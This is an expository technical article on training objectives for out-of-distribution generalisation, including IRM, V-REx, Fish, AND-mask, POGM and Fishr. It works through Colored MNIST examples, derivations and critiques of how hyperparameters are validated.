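# Gradient-matching and risk-equality objectives for out-of-distribution generalisation: Fishr, V-REx and their limits

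## Training environments, shortcuts and the idea of invariance

Gradient-matching and risk-equality objectives help train machine-learning models that must work on data unlike their training data. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on its training examples. These methods add a penalty that grows when a chosen quantity differs between training data from different conditions. V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) compares the average loss, Fishr compares the variance of the loss gradients, and a few related methods compare average gradients. Researchers hope that a model for which the quantity matches across conditions relies on relationships that hold everywhere.

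The goal is out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning good performance on data whose distribution differs from anything seen in training. Failures are common and sometimes serious. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) cites the deep-learning systems built to detect coronavirus from chest scans. Most proved useless in the clinic because the networks had relied on biases in the training data, such as the patient's age or body position.

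Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues describe the same failure with cows and camels in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a network can sort the training photographs quite well by the colour of the landscape, but it fails on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is a stable feature, while the landscape is a spurious one, meaning an input feature whose relation to the label changes with the conditions.

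### Environments and ordinary training

An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. Many papers call it a domain.

Keeping data from different environments separate preserves information that pooling destroys. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different groups of writers, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes. After the shuffle, nobody can tell which properties of a digit stay the same from writer to writer. Similarly, if cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cow and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, and all these methods depend on that difference.

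The risk of a model is its average loss on one environment. For a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, a loss function $\ell$ and an environment $e$ with data distribution $P_e$,

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over all the training data. When the environments are the same size, this is the average of their risks. The average doesn't distinguish stable features from spurious ones, so a model trained with ERM will use either kind if it lowers the pooled loss.

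In a small linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a target $Y$ is the sum of its cause $X_1$, which has variance $\sigma^2$, and noise of the same variance. An effect $X_2$ is the sum of $Y$ and noise of variance 1. One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both inputs puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect. These weights are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The regression relies almost entirely on the effect because it is a nearly clean copy of the target. With the cause alone as input, the coefficient is exactly 1 in both environments. In a new environment where something fixes $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, the predictor that uses both inputs is off by more than 900,000, while the one that uses only the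 cause works as before.

### Colored MNIST

Most methods in this field are first tested on Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed to make ERM fail. The task is to classify digits as below 5 or not. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, which is flipped at random 25% of the time to give the final label. The image is then coloured red for label 1 and green for label 0, but the colour is also flipped at random, at a rate that depends on the environment. Colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

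Because of the 25% label noise, a model that reads every digit perfectly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every environment. A model that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% at test.

The training data do little to make a model hedge between colour and shape. Across the two training environments together, colour is right 85% of the time (odds of 17 to 3) and shape 75% of the time (3 to 1). When the two disagree, the evidence favours colour by nearly 2 to 1, so a model that fits the pooled data well gives a probability of about 65% to the label that matches the colour. For the same kind of image at test time, the true probability of that label is under 4%.

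### The invariant predictor and the IRMv1 penalty

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, starts from a definition of what the model should have learned. Split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. The representation elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if a single classifier is optimal on top of it in all of them at once:

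$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

For the usual losses, this means that the expected label, given the features, must be the same in every environment where those features occur. In Colored MNIST, shape meets this condition because a digit of 5 or more has label 1 with probability 75% in every environment. Colour does not, because a red digit has label 1 with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

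A representation that throws the whole image away also passes, and it is useless. So IRM combines the two demands and minimises the sum of the training risks, subject to the condition that $w$ is optimal in each environment. As stated this is very hard to compute, because every check of the condition is itself an optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, swaps the condition for a penalty:

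$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\Phi$ is now the entire model, and $w$ is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the model's output. The derivative measures whether a slightly larger or smaller scale would lower the risk in environment $e$. If 1 is already the best scale in that environment, the derivative is zero. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss.

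Suppose that a model trained on Colored MNIST uses only colour and that ERM has fitted it to the pooled data, so that it assigns 85% probability to the label the colour indicates. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In the 80% environment the model is overconfident, so a smaller scale would reduce the loss, and the derivative is about +0.09. In the 90% environment it is underconfident, and the derivative is about −0.09. The squares of these derivatives add up to a penalty of 0.015. A model that uses only shape and assigns 75% probability to the label the shape indicates has a derivative of zero in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

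A penalty of 0.015 is small compared with the reduction in risk from using colour. Summed over the two environments, the risk is about 0.85 for the colour model and about 1.12 for the shape model, so the shape model has a lower objective than the colour model only if $\lambda$ is above roughly 19. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore determine which feature the model uses. IRM can also fail whatever the value of $\lambda$, and several later objectives keep its aim but replace its penalty.

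### What can be compared across environments

We cannot observe invariance, because the relevant definition covers environments for which we have no data. Even on the training environments, checking it directly would require a search over classifiers. But training produces a risk and a set of gradients for each environment at every step, and these are easy to compare.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, explains that the correlation between colour and label in Colored MNIST differs between environments, so a predictor that uses colour has a different risk in each. In this case, unequal risks indicate that the predictor uses a spurious feature.

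The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. In the colour example, the derivatives in the two environments were +0.09 and −0.09. Their average is zero, so ERM leaves the scale unchanged, although training on either environment alone would change it, in opposite directions. Comparing the gradients before averaging them reveals this conflict.

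A finer comparison uses single examples. Following the notation of Ramé and colleagues, let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ of environment $e$, which has $n_e$ examples. The gradient mean and the gradient variance are

$$g_e = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i} g_e^i, \qquad v_e = \frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i}\big(g_e^i - g_e\big)^2,$$

with the square taken separately for each weight. The mean gives the average direction in which the examples push the weights, and the variance gives how much they disagree with one another. For the two simple models above, with the dummy scale as the only weight, the design of Colored MNIST fixes all of these values:

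| | Colour model, 80% environment | Colour model, 90% environment | Shape model, either environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Risk | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient mean | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Gradient variance | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Every row differs between environments for the colour model and agrees for the shape model. Real data are messier. If one environment has noisier labels, even a perfect shape model has a higher risk there, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish inherent noise from underfitting. A model can also have equal risks without learning anything useful, since one that answers 50% to everything has the same risk in every environment. Agreement between environments is therefore a proxy for invariance, and its reliability depends on the data.

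The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Suppose that two environments have the same minimum loss at the same value of some weight, but the second derivative is 1 in one and 100 in the other. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the first environment and by 0.5 in the second. At the minimum, the risks and mean gradients are equal, and only the curvature differs. Ramé and colleagues use the gradient variance partly because it approximates the diagonal of the Hessian, which requires far too much computation to calculate in full for a large network.

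### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In correlation shift, the relationship between features and labels changes. In diversity shift, the test data include kinds of input not seen in training.

Their formal version assumes that the causes of the label work the same way in training and test, and that each label is equally frequent in both. It then looks at the remaining features $z$, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ at test. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

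$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that hardly ever occur in one of the environments from counting for much.

Colored MNIST is an almost pure case of correlation shift when colour is the feature. Red and green occur about equally often in training and at test, so $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is zero. The probability of label 1 given red falls from 90% in one of the training environments to 10% at test, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.8. If the test digits were all blue, no colour would appear in both training and test, so $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ zero. A more natural example of diversity shift is PACS, a dataset of images in four styles, where a model might be trained on photographs,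 art and cartoons and tested on sketches.

The distinction matters because an invariance penalty has a clear purpose only under correlation shift. When the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not, every predictor is already invariant in IRM's sense, so *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that methods promoting invariance alone should not improve on ERM. It argues that V-REx should, because equalising risks can make a model more robust to changes in which inputs are common. Most image benchmarks resemble PACS more than Colored MNIST. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the widely used DomainBed test suite with seven image datasets, and identifies Colored MNIST as the only one where the environment alters the relation between image and label.

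### Two ways to choose the hyperparameters

Researchers must set the penalty weight, the learning rate and other hyperparameters. In ordinary machine learning, they hold back some data that resemble the test data and keep the settings that do best on them. In OOD generalisation, no such data should be available, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

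Under training-domain validation, the researcher holds back part of each training environment, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. Under test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, the researcher keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment.

Training-domain and test-domain validation can select different models. For example, a training run on Colored MNIST with $\lambda = 0$ might learn to use colour, while one with a large $\lambda$ might learn to use shape. If the colour model scores 85% on held-out training data and the shape model 75%, training-domain validation selects the colour model, which gets 10% at test. Test-domain validation selects the shape model. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the drop in accuracy that many methods suffer under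 DomainBed's protocol to this kind of spurious correlation in the validation set. Ye and colleagues say that training-domain validation may be improper for data with strong correlation shift, and they use test-domain validation on Colored MNIST.

Test-domain validation uses information that a real deployment would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark, and where they report it, they allow only 20 hyperparameter settings per method, fix the number of training steps, and use only the final model from each run. Even with these limits, it may bias a comparison. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks have more freedom to fit the test data, and ERM has less of that freedom than its rivals because it has no penalty weight to tune. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol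 of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps to training-domain validation for fairness but questions whether it is the best guide. Whichever rule a study uses, it has to apply the same rule to its ERM baseline, or part of any gain may come from the tuning.

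## Objectives that equalise risks or align average gradients

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes two objectives, MM-REx and V-REx, that compare the risks of the training environments. Both extend group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the risk on the worst training environment instead of the average risk.

Group DRO also protects against every mixture of the training environments. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the training risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in these mixtures, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

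### Extrapolating the risks

MM-REx (minimax risk extrapolation) allows the weights in the average to be negative, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. They must still add up to 1. With $m$ training environments, the objective is the worst combination of this kind:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta) = \max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R_e(\theta).$$

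The second expression follows because the worst combination gives every environment the smallest weight allowed and puts the remaining weight on the environment with the highest risk. With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the objective is group DRO. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the higher-risk environment gets weight 2 and the other gets weight −1.

On Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. Since risk is linear in the data distribution, the negatively weighted combination $2R_{80} - R_{90}$ equals the model's risk in an environment with 2 × 80% − 90% = 70% agreement. With $\lambda_{\min} = -7$, the weights are 8 and −7 and the agreement is 10%, as in the test environment. MM-REx can therefore train for that environment without any data from it. Below $\lambda_{\min} = -8$, the agreement would be negative, so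 some examples would need negative probabilities and no real dataset would match.

Choosing $\lambda_{\min}$ means guessing how far the test data will move along the directions in which the training environments differ.

### V-REx and gradient ascent

V-REx replaces the maximum with a penalty on the variance of the risks. Writing $\bar R$ for the average risk,

$$J(\theta) = \bar R(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big(R_e(\theta) - \bar R(\theta)\big)^2 .$$

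The original version sums the risks instead of averaging them, so it needs a $\beta$ $m$ times as large for the same trade-off. With $\beta = 0$ the objective is ERM, and as $\beta$ grows, equalising the risks comes to matter more than reducing them. With two environments, MM-REx is equivalent to penalising the absolute difference between the risks, while V-REx penalises the squared difference.

Differentiating the objective gives

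$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big[\,1 + 2\beta\,(R_e - \bar R)\,\big]\,\nabla R_e .$$

The derivative of $\bar R$ inside the penalty drops out because the deviations from the average add up to zero. What remains is the ERM gradient with a factor in front of each environment's contribution. The factor is above 1 where the risk is above average and below 1 where it is below average. It turns negative when

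$$R_e < \bar R - \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

A negative factor reverses the training step, so the contribution from that environment is gradient ascent, which pushes its risk up.

For the model that uses only colour and is 85% confident, the risks are 0.509 in the 80% environment and 0.336 in the 90% environment, averaging 0.423. The factor on the 90% environment becomes negative once $\beta$ exceeds about 5.8. At $\beta = 20$ the factors are 4.5 and −2.5, so the update worsens the fit to the environment where colour works best. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls raising a training risk counter-intuitive but argues that good performance on new environments can require it.

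As the risks approach each other, both V-REx factors return smoothly to 1. The MM-REx factors stay constant until a different environment has the highest risk, then swap abruptly. This may be why V-REx trained more stably and did better on Colored MNIST. V-REx also adds little computation, since it only multiplies the ordinary gradients by new factors.

### How large the penalty weight must be

For a predictor that uses only colour and assigns probability $p$ to the label the colour indicates, the two risks differ by $0.1\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their variance is the square of half that difference:

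$$\mathrm{Var} = 0.0025\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 .$$

At 85% confidence, the variance is 0.0075. A shape-only predictor with 75% confidence has a risk of 0.562 in both environments and zero variance, so its objective is 0.562 for any $\beta$. This is lower than the objective of the 85% colour predictor when $\beta$ exceeds $(0.562 - 0.423)/0.0075$, or about 19.

But a colour predictor can also lower the variance of its risks by becoming less confident. At 68% confidence, its risks are 0.536 and 0.461. The average risk rises to 0.499, but the variance falls by four fifths.

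| Predictor | Average risk | Variance of risks | Objective at $\beta = 20$ | Objective at $\beta = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 85% confident | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.573 | 0.799 |
| Colour, 68% confident | 0.499 | 0.0014 | 0.527 | 0.570 |
| Shape, 75% confident | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

At $\beta = 20$, the less confident colour predictor still has a lower objective than the shape predictor. The shape predictor has a lower objective than every colour-only predictor only once $\beta$ reaches about 45. Just below that value, the best colour-only predictor has a confidence of about 68%. IRMv1 behaves differently because its penalty also grows when a model is underconfident. Allowing the colour predictor's confidence to vary raises the $\lambda$ at which the shape predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only from 18.6 to about 19.5.

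A network can also combine the two features by adding a score for shape and a score for colour, both in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Adding a small colour score $c$ to the pure shape predictor lowers the average risk in proportion to $c$ but raises the variance only in proportion to $c^2$. Some reliance on colour therefore lowers the objective at every finite $\beta$. If the shape score stays at 1.10, its value for the pure shape predictor, the best colour score is about 0.56 at $\beta = 100$ and 0.09 at $\beta = 1{,}000$. The predicted label follows shape in both cases, but at $\beta = 100$ the predictor is 84% confident when the colour agrees and 63% when it doesn't.

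MM-REx can remove a predictor's reliance on colour completely at a finite $\lambda_{\min}$. At $\lambda_{\min} = -3$, colour and label agree 50% of the time in the extrapolated environment, so colour is uninformative there and the best predictor does not use it.

These thresholds assume that the risks are known exactly and that the model can reach the minimum. The original V-REx search on Colored MNIST sampled penalty weights between 100 and a million, well above the values at which relying on shape first gives a lower objective than relying on colour.

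### Timing, changing inputs and noise

Using a large $\beta$ from the first step tends to fail because, before the network has learned useful features, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to make the same prediction for every input. Another problem appears late in training. Once a large network has memorised its training examples, all its losses are close to zero, so the variance of the risks is too, whatever features the network uses. In the Colored MNIST experiments, training with ERM alone eventually reduced the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties in this way.

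The developers got their best results by raising the penalty weight sharply after roughly 100 passes through the data. They suggest doing this when ordinary overfitting begins, which a researcher can detect without test data. But they derived the rule from their Colored MNIST runs and say it needs checking on another task.

Equalising risks can help even if no feature changes its meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates this with a model that must guess which of two classes an input belongs to, when mistakes on one class have a higher loss. Suppose that misclassifying a class A input has a loss of 3, misclassifying a class B input has a loss of 1, and 50% of inputs are A in one training environment and 70% in the other. Always answering A gives the lowest risk in both (0.5 and 0.3), so ERM and group DRO choose it. Answering A 75% of the time gives a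 risk of 0.75 in every environment, whatever its share of A inputs. If only 10% of the test inputs are A, always answering A has a risk of 0.9, so the equalised predictor is safer there, but its average training risk is almost twice as high.

Unequal noise is a more serious problem. In the earlier linear example, the noise in the target had variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the effect $X_2$ copied the target with noise of variance 1. Predicting from the cause gives squared errors of 10 and 20, while using $X_2$ itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both environments. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the effect at every value of $\beta$, and the gap widens as $\beta$ grows. IRMv1's penalty is zero for the cause and positive when $X_2$ itself is the prediction. The V-REx developers found the same pattern in simulations, where the method did well when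 the noise in the effects varied between environments and badly when the noise in the target varied.

### IGA and the distance between gradients

A risk is a single number, while a gradient has an entry for every weight, so comparing gradients can show which weights' entries differ between environments. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) treats gradient matching as one family of methods. It argues that a model with a sufficiently strong form of causal invariance has matching gradients across environments, so training for matching gradients should encourage that invariance. This conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because gradients can match for other reasons.

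Suppose a model has two weights, with mean gradients $g_A = (3, 1)$ in environment A and $g_B = (-1, 1)$ in environment B. The gradients are equal for the second weight but have opposite signs for the first. ERM steps against their average, $(1, 1)$. To first order, a small step lowers the risk in A and leaves the risk in B unchanged.

IGA (inter-gradient alignment), which Masanori Koyama and Shoichiro Yamaguchi proposed in 2020, adds a penalty on the spread of the gradient means:

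$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big\| g_e - \bar g \big\|^2 .$$

With two environments, this is a quarter of the squared distance $\|g_A - g_B\|^2$. The squared distance in the example is 16, and all of it comes from the first weight.

To minimise the penalty, training must differentiate something that is already a derivative. For two environments with Hessians $H_A$ and $H_B$,

$$\nabla \|g_A - g_B\|^2 = 2\,(H_A - H_B)(g_A - g_B).$$

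Software can compute such a product without building the Hessians, but every step then costs more time and memory than a step of ERM.

The formula also shows that a large penalty can have no effect. Suppose the colour predictor on Colored MNIST has only one weight, the scale of its output. The curvature depends on the model's confidence and not on the labels, so the two environments have the same Hessian at every scale. The penalty is then constant, and IGA trains the model exactly as ERM does.

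The main known defect of IGA appears when one set of weights is optimal in every training environment. All the gradient means are then zero, so the penalty is zero and IGA has the same solution as ERM. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, give a small example with four binary features:

- Half of the examples have every feature off and the label 0.
- Another 40% have the invariant feature on, together with a feature specific to their environment, and always have the label 1.
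- The last 10% have only the invariant feature on, and 30% of these have the label 1.

Within any environment, the specific feature predicts the label with 97% accuracy and the invariant one with 93%. ERM learns the specific feature of each training environment separately and fits all of these environments well, but its accuracy falls to 57% in a new environment whose specific feature it has never seen. IGA's gradient penalty does not discourage such a solution.

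### Fish and the inner product

Fish, the method that Shi and colleagues proposed, rewards a large inner product between the gradient means. The reason comes from a first-order approximation. If the weights take a small step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient of environment A, the risk in B becomes

$$R_B(\theta - \alpha g_A) \approx R_B(\theta) - \alpha\, g_A \cdot g_B .$$

A positive inner product means that learning from A also helps on B. In the two-weight example, the inner product is $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -2$, so a small gradient step on A alone increases the loss on B. The full objective is the ERM loss minus a weight $\gamma$ times the average inner product over all pairs of environments.

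Minimising this directly needs second derivatives, as in IGA. Fish avoids them with a short loop:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. Go through the training environments in random order. For each one, draw a batch of examples and take an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the copy.
3. Move the original weights part of the way towards the copy, and start again.

The loop works because each step changes the point at which the next gradient is measured. With two environments, a step on A shifts the weights by $-\alpha g_A$. The gradient of B at the new point is roughly $g_B - \alpha H_B g_A$, so after both steps the copy has moved by

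$$-\alpha\,(g_A + g_B) + \alpha^2 H_B\, g_A .$$

The opposite order gives $\alpha^2 H_A g_B$ as the last term. The average over the two orders is

$$-\alpha\,(g_A + g_B) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla\,(g_A \cdot g_B),$$

which is an ERM step plus a small push towards a larger inner product. Shi and colleagues prove the general version, that what remains of the Fish update after subtracting the ERM part points in the right direction as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

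The theorem covers only the direction of the push. In the two-environment case the loop corresponds to $\gamma = \alpha/4$, so Fish comes closer to ERM as $\alpha$ gets smaller. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish doesn't allow direct control over $\gamma$. They derived a version that does, but changing $\gamma$ made little difference in their experiments.

Fish ran about 10 times faster than direct optimisation on a synthetic dataset of coloured squares and ovals, in which every environment pairs the two shapes with its own two colours. On the four-feature example, both methods reached 93% accuracy in training and test. Another experiment checked that the environments mattered by shuffling the examples, so that Fish's batches no longer came from separate environments. With 10 environments of coloured shapes, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is chance. On natural images, the same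 change lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

The inner product increases when the gradients become larger as well as when they become better aligned. Fish can therefore favour a solution that ERM would move away from, but the objective can also reward a poor fit. Shi and colleagues had to normalise the inner product when optimising it directly, because otherwise the gradients exploded. They also report that Fish struggles to beat ERM on field data with hundreds or thousands of environments.

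### Masking the gradients

AND-mask, which Giambattista Parascandolo and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the update instead of the loss. For each weight, it looks at the sign of the gradient in every environment and updates the weight only if enough of the signs agree. With $m$ environments and an agreement threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the mask for weight $j$ is

$$M_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}([g_e]_j)\big| \ge \tau m, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

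Training multiplies the average gradient by this mask. In the two-weight example, the update direction changes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. With five environments, $\tau = 0.6$ requires at least four to agree in sign, because four matching signs and one opposite sign have an average of magnitude $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$.

The mask is meant to replace an arithmetic mean with something closer to a geometric one. Near a minimum, the gradient for a weight is the curvature times the distance to the minimum, so averaging gradients amounts to averaging curvatures. If the curvature is 100 in one environment and 0.0001 in another, the arithmetic mean is about 50, and the first environment determines almost all of the update. The geometric mean is 0.1. It is large only if the curvature is substantial in every environment, just as a logical AND is true only if all its parts are. A geometric mean of gradients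 makes sense only when their signs agree, which is why the method uses a mask.

AND-mask needs no second derivatives, but it needs a separate gradient from each environment. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) examines its defects. The main one is the dead zone, a region of the weight space where the signs conflict and the masked gradient is zero. With $m$ environments, each weight has $2^m$ possible sign patterns, and only two of them permit an update when $\tau = 1$. If all patterns were equally likely, the mask would block a weight half the time with two environments and 99.997% of the time with 16. Real gradients are correlated, so these figures overstate the problem, but they show how quickly full agreement becomes rare as the number of environments grows.

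AND-mask escapes from dead zones largely through momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the method failed without momentum on Spirals, a synthetic dataset with 16 environments on which AND-mask was first tested. Its accuracy also depended on the initial weights and fell when they added noise to the data. Noise matters because the mask ignores gradient size, so a tiny gradient with an uncertain sign can block an update even when the gradients from all the other environments agree in sign.

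In Colored MNIST, if the colour predictor's only weight is its scale, increasing that scale lowers the loss in both environments until the predictor is 80% confident. The gradients have the same sign up to that point, so AND-mask lets the model learn colour just as ERM does. The signs conflict only between 80% and 90% confidence, where the mask freezes the weight. AND-mask never pushes the model back towards shape, whereas V-REx at $\beta = 20$ would lower the confidence straight away. Fish's inner product is also positive below 80% confidence, so Fish treats colour as a shared feature over that range.

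SAND-mask (smoothed AND-mask) takes the size of the gradients into account. The weight on each update is

$$M_j = \max\left(0,\ \tanh\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \mathrm{sign}([g_e]_j)\right| - \tau\right)\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their mean. With $\tau = 0.9$, gradients of 1.0 and 1.2 get a weight of almost exactly 1, while gradients of 0.1 and 2.0 get only about 0.12. AND-mask would apply both updates in full.

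Shahtalebi and colleagues argue that the check on size makes it safe to lower $\tau$, which shrinks the dead zones. The formula supports this for three or more environments. With two, conflicting signs always average to zero, so the mask is zero for any $\tau$ above zero, and SAND-mask has the same dead zones as AND-mask. This is hard to reconcile with their two-environment illustration, in which SAND-mask has no dead zones.

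SAND-mask also did poorly on Spirals, reaching 49.2% under training-domain validation, compared with 88.0% for AND-mask and 45.8% for ERM. Under test-domain validation, ERM reached 94.2% and AND-mask 97.3%, so most of AND-mask's lead over ERM on this dataset depends on how the model is selected.

Shahtalebi and colleagues list another limitation of both masks. A mask is not part of the loss, so it can't indicate that the model has reached a good invariant solution. As long as the training loss can fall, the updates that pass the mask keep improving the fit to the training data, even if the model then generalises worse.

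### Pareto optimal gradient matching

In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) try to keep the inner product from Fish while avoiding its loop over the environments. They argue that visiting the environments one after another makes the update swing towards the one just visited. They measured the angle between Fish's updates and the updates from training on each environment alone. On Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles fluctuated considerably, and Fish was no better aligned than ERM.

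Shi and colleagues had reported the opposite on their coloured shapes, where the inner product rose during training with Fish and stayed flat with ERM. The two studies used different datasets and compared different quantities, so both results may be right. The derivation above gives some support to the complaint about fluctuation, because the symmetrical push towards agreement appears only in the average over orders, and a single pass contains just one of the two terms.

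Pareto optimal gradient matching (POGM) trains a separate copy of the model on each environment for a few steps, always from the same starting weights. The movement of each copy, $h_e$, stands in for that environment's gradient. POGM then looks for a combined update $h$ that makes the smallest of the inner products $h \cdot h_e$ as large as possible, while staying within a set distance of the average update $\bar h$. The solution has the form

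$$h = \bar h + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\frac{\|\bar h\|}{\|h_\pi\|}\, h_\pi, \qquad h_\pi = \sum_e \pi_e h_e,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the permitted distance and the weights $\pi_e$ are non-negative and add up to 1. (The theorem as printed has $\kappa$ in place of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, but its proof leads to the square root.) Finding $\pi$ is a small problem with one unknown per environment, and no step needs second derivatives. With $\kappa = 0$ the update is the ERM average.

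In the two-weight example, let the updates from A and B be $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ and set $\kappa = 0.5$. The average update $(1, 1)$ has an inner product of 4 with A and 0 with B. The solution puts all of $\pi$ on B, which changes the update to about $(0.29, 1.71)$. Its inner products with A and B are 2.6 and 1.4, so both environments now benefit.

Using test-domain validation, Do and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.7% for POGM over the seven DomainBed datasets, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. For training-domain validation, they report only results for different POGM settings, the best of which averages 66.9%. Shahtalebi and colleagues report an average of 66.6% for ERM under that rule. The comparison is approximate because it uses figures from two papers, but it suggests that POGM's three-point lead over ERM almost disappears without access to test data. The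 number of repeated runs behind the main result is also unclear, since the main text mentions three and the appendix two.

Do and colleagues warn that POGM may need more memory than is available for very large models. In their comparison, it also does worse than V-REx on Colored MNIST, with 66.3% against 67.0%. They attribute this to POGM's learned update lying between those of the training environments, which suits test environments that also lie between them. POGM's weights are all positive, and no positive combination of the training environments' 80% and 90% agreement comes close to the test environment's 10%. V-REx can reach 10% because some of its weights are negative.

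IGA, Fish, the masks and POGM all reduce each environment to one average gradient or update. Near a minimum that the training environments share, these averages are close to zero whichever features the model uses, so they provide little information about those features. Ramé and colleagues object that averaging discards the variation among the gradients of individual examples within an environment, which Fishr compares across environments.

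## Fishr: matching the variance of gradients

Suppose two examples from environment A have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, and two from environment B have gradients of +3 and −3. Both environments have a mean gradient of zero, so IGA's penalty is zero. The variances are 2 and 18, and Fishr penalises this difference.

### The penalty

The gradient variance $v_e$ is a vector with one entry for each weight. Fishr computes this vector for each of the $m$ training environments, averages the vectors, and measures how far each one lies from the average:

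$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fishr}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_e v_e .$$

The full objective is the average risk plus $\lambda$ times this penalty, so $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM. With two environments, the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance between the two vectors. In the example above, it is $(18-2)^2/4 = 64$.

The 85% confident colour model on Colored MNIST has gradient variances of 0.48 and 0.27, which give a penalty of 0.011 on the scale of the output. The penalty is zero for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 13.

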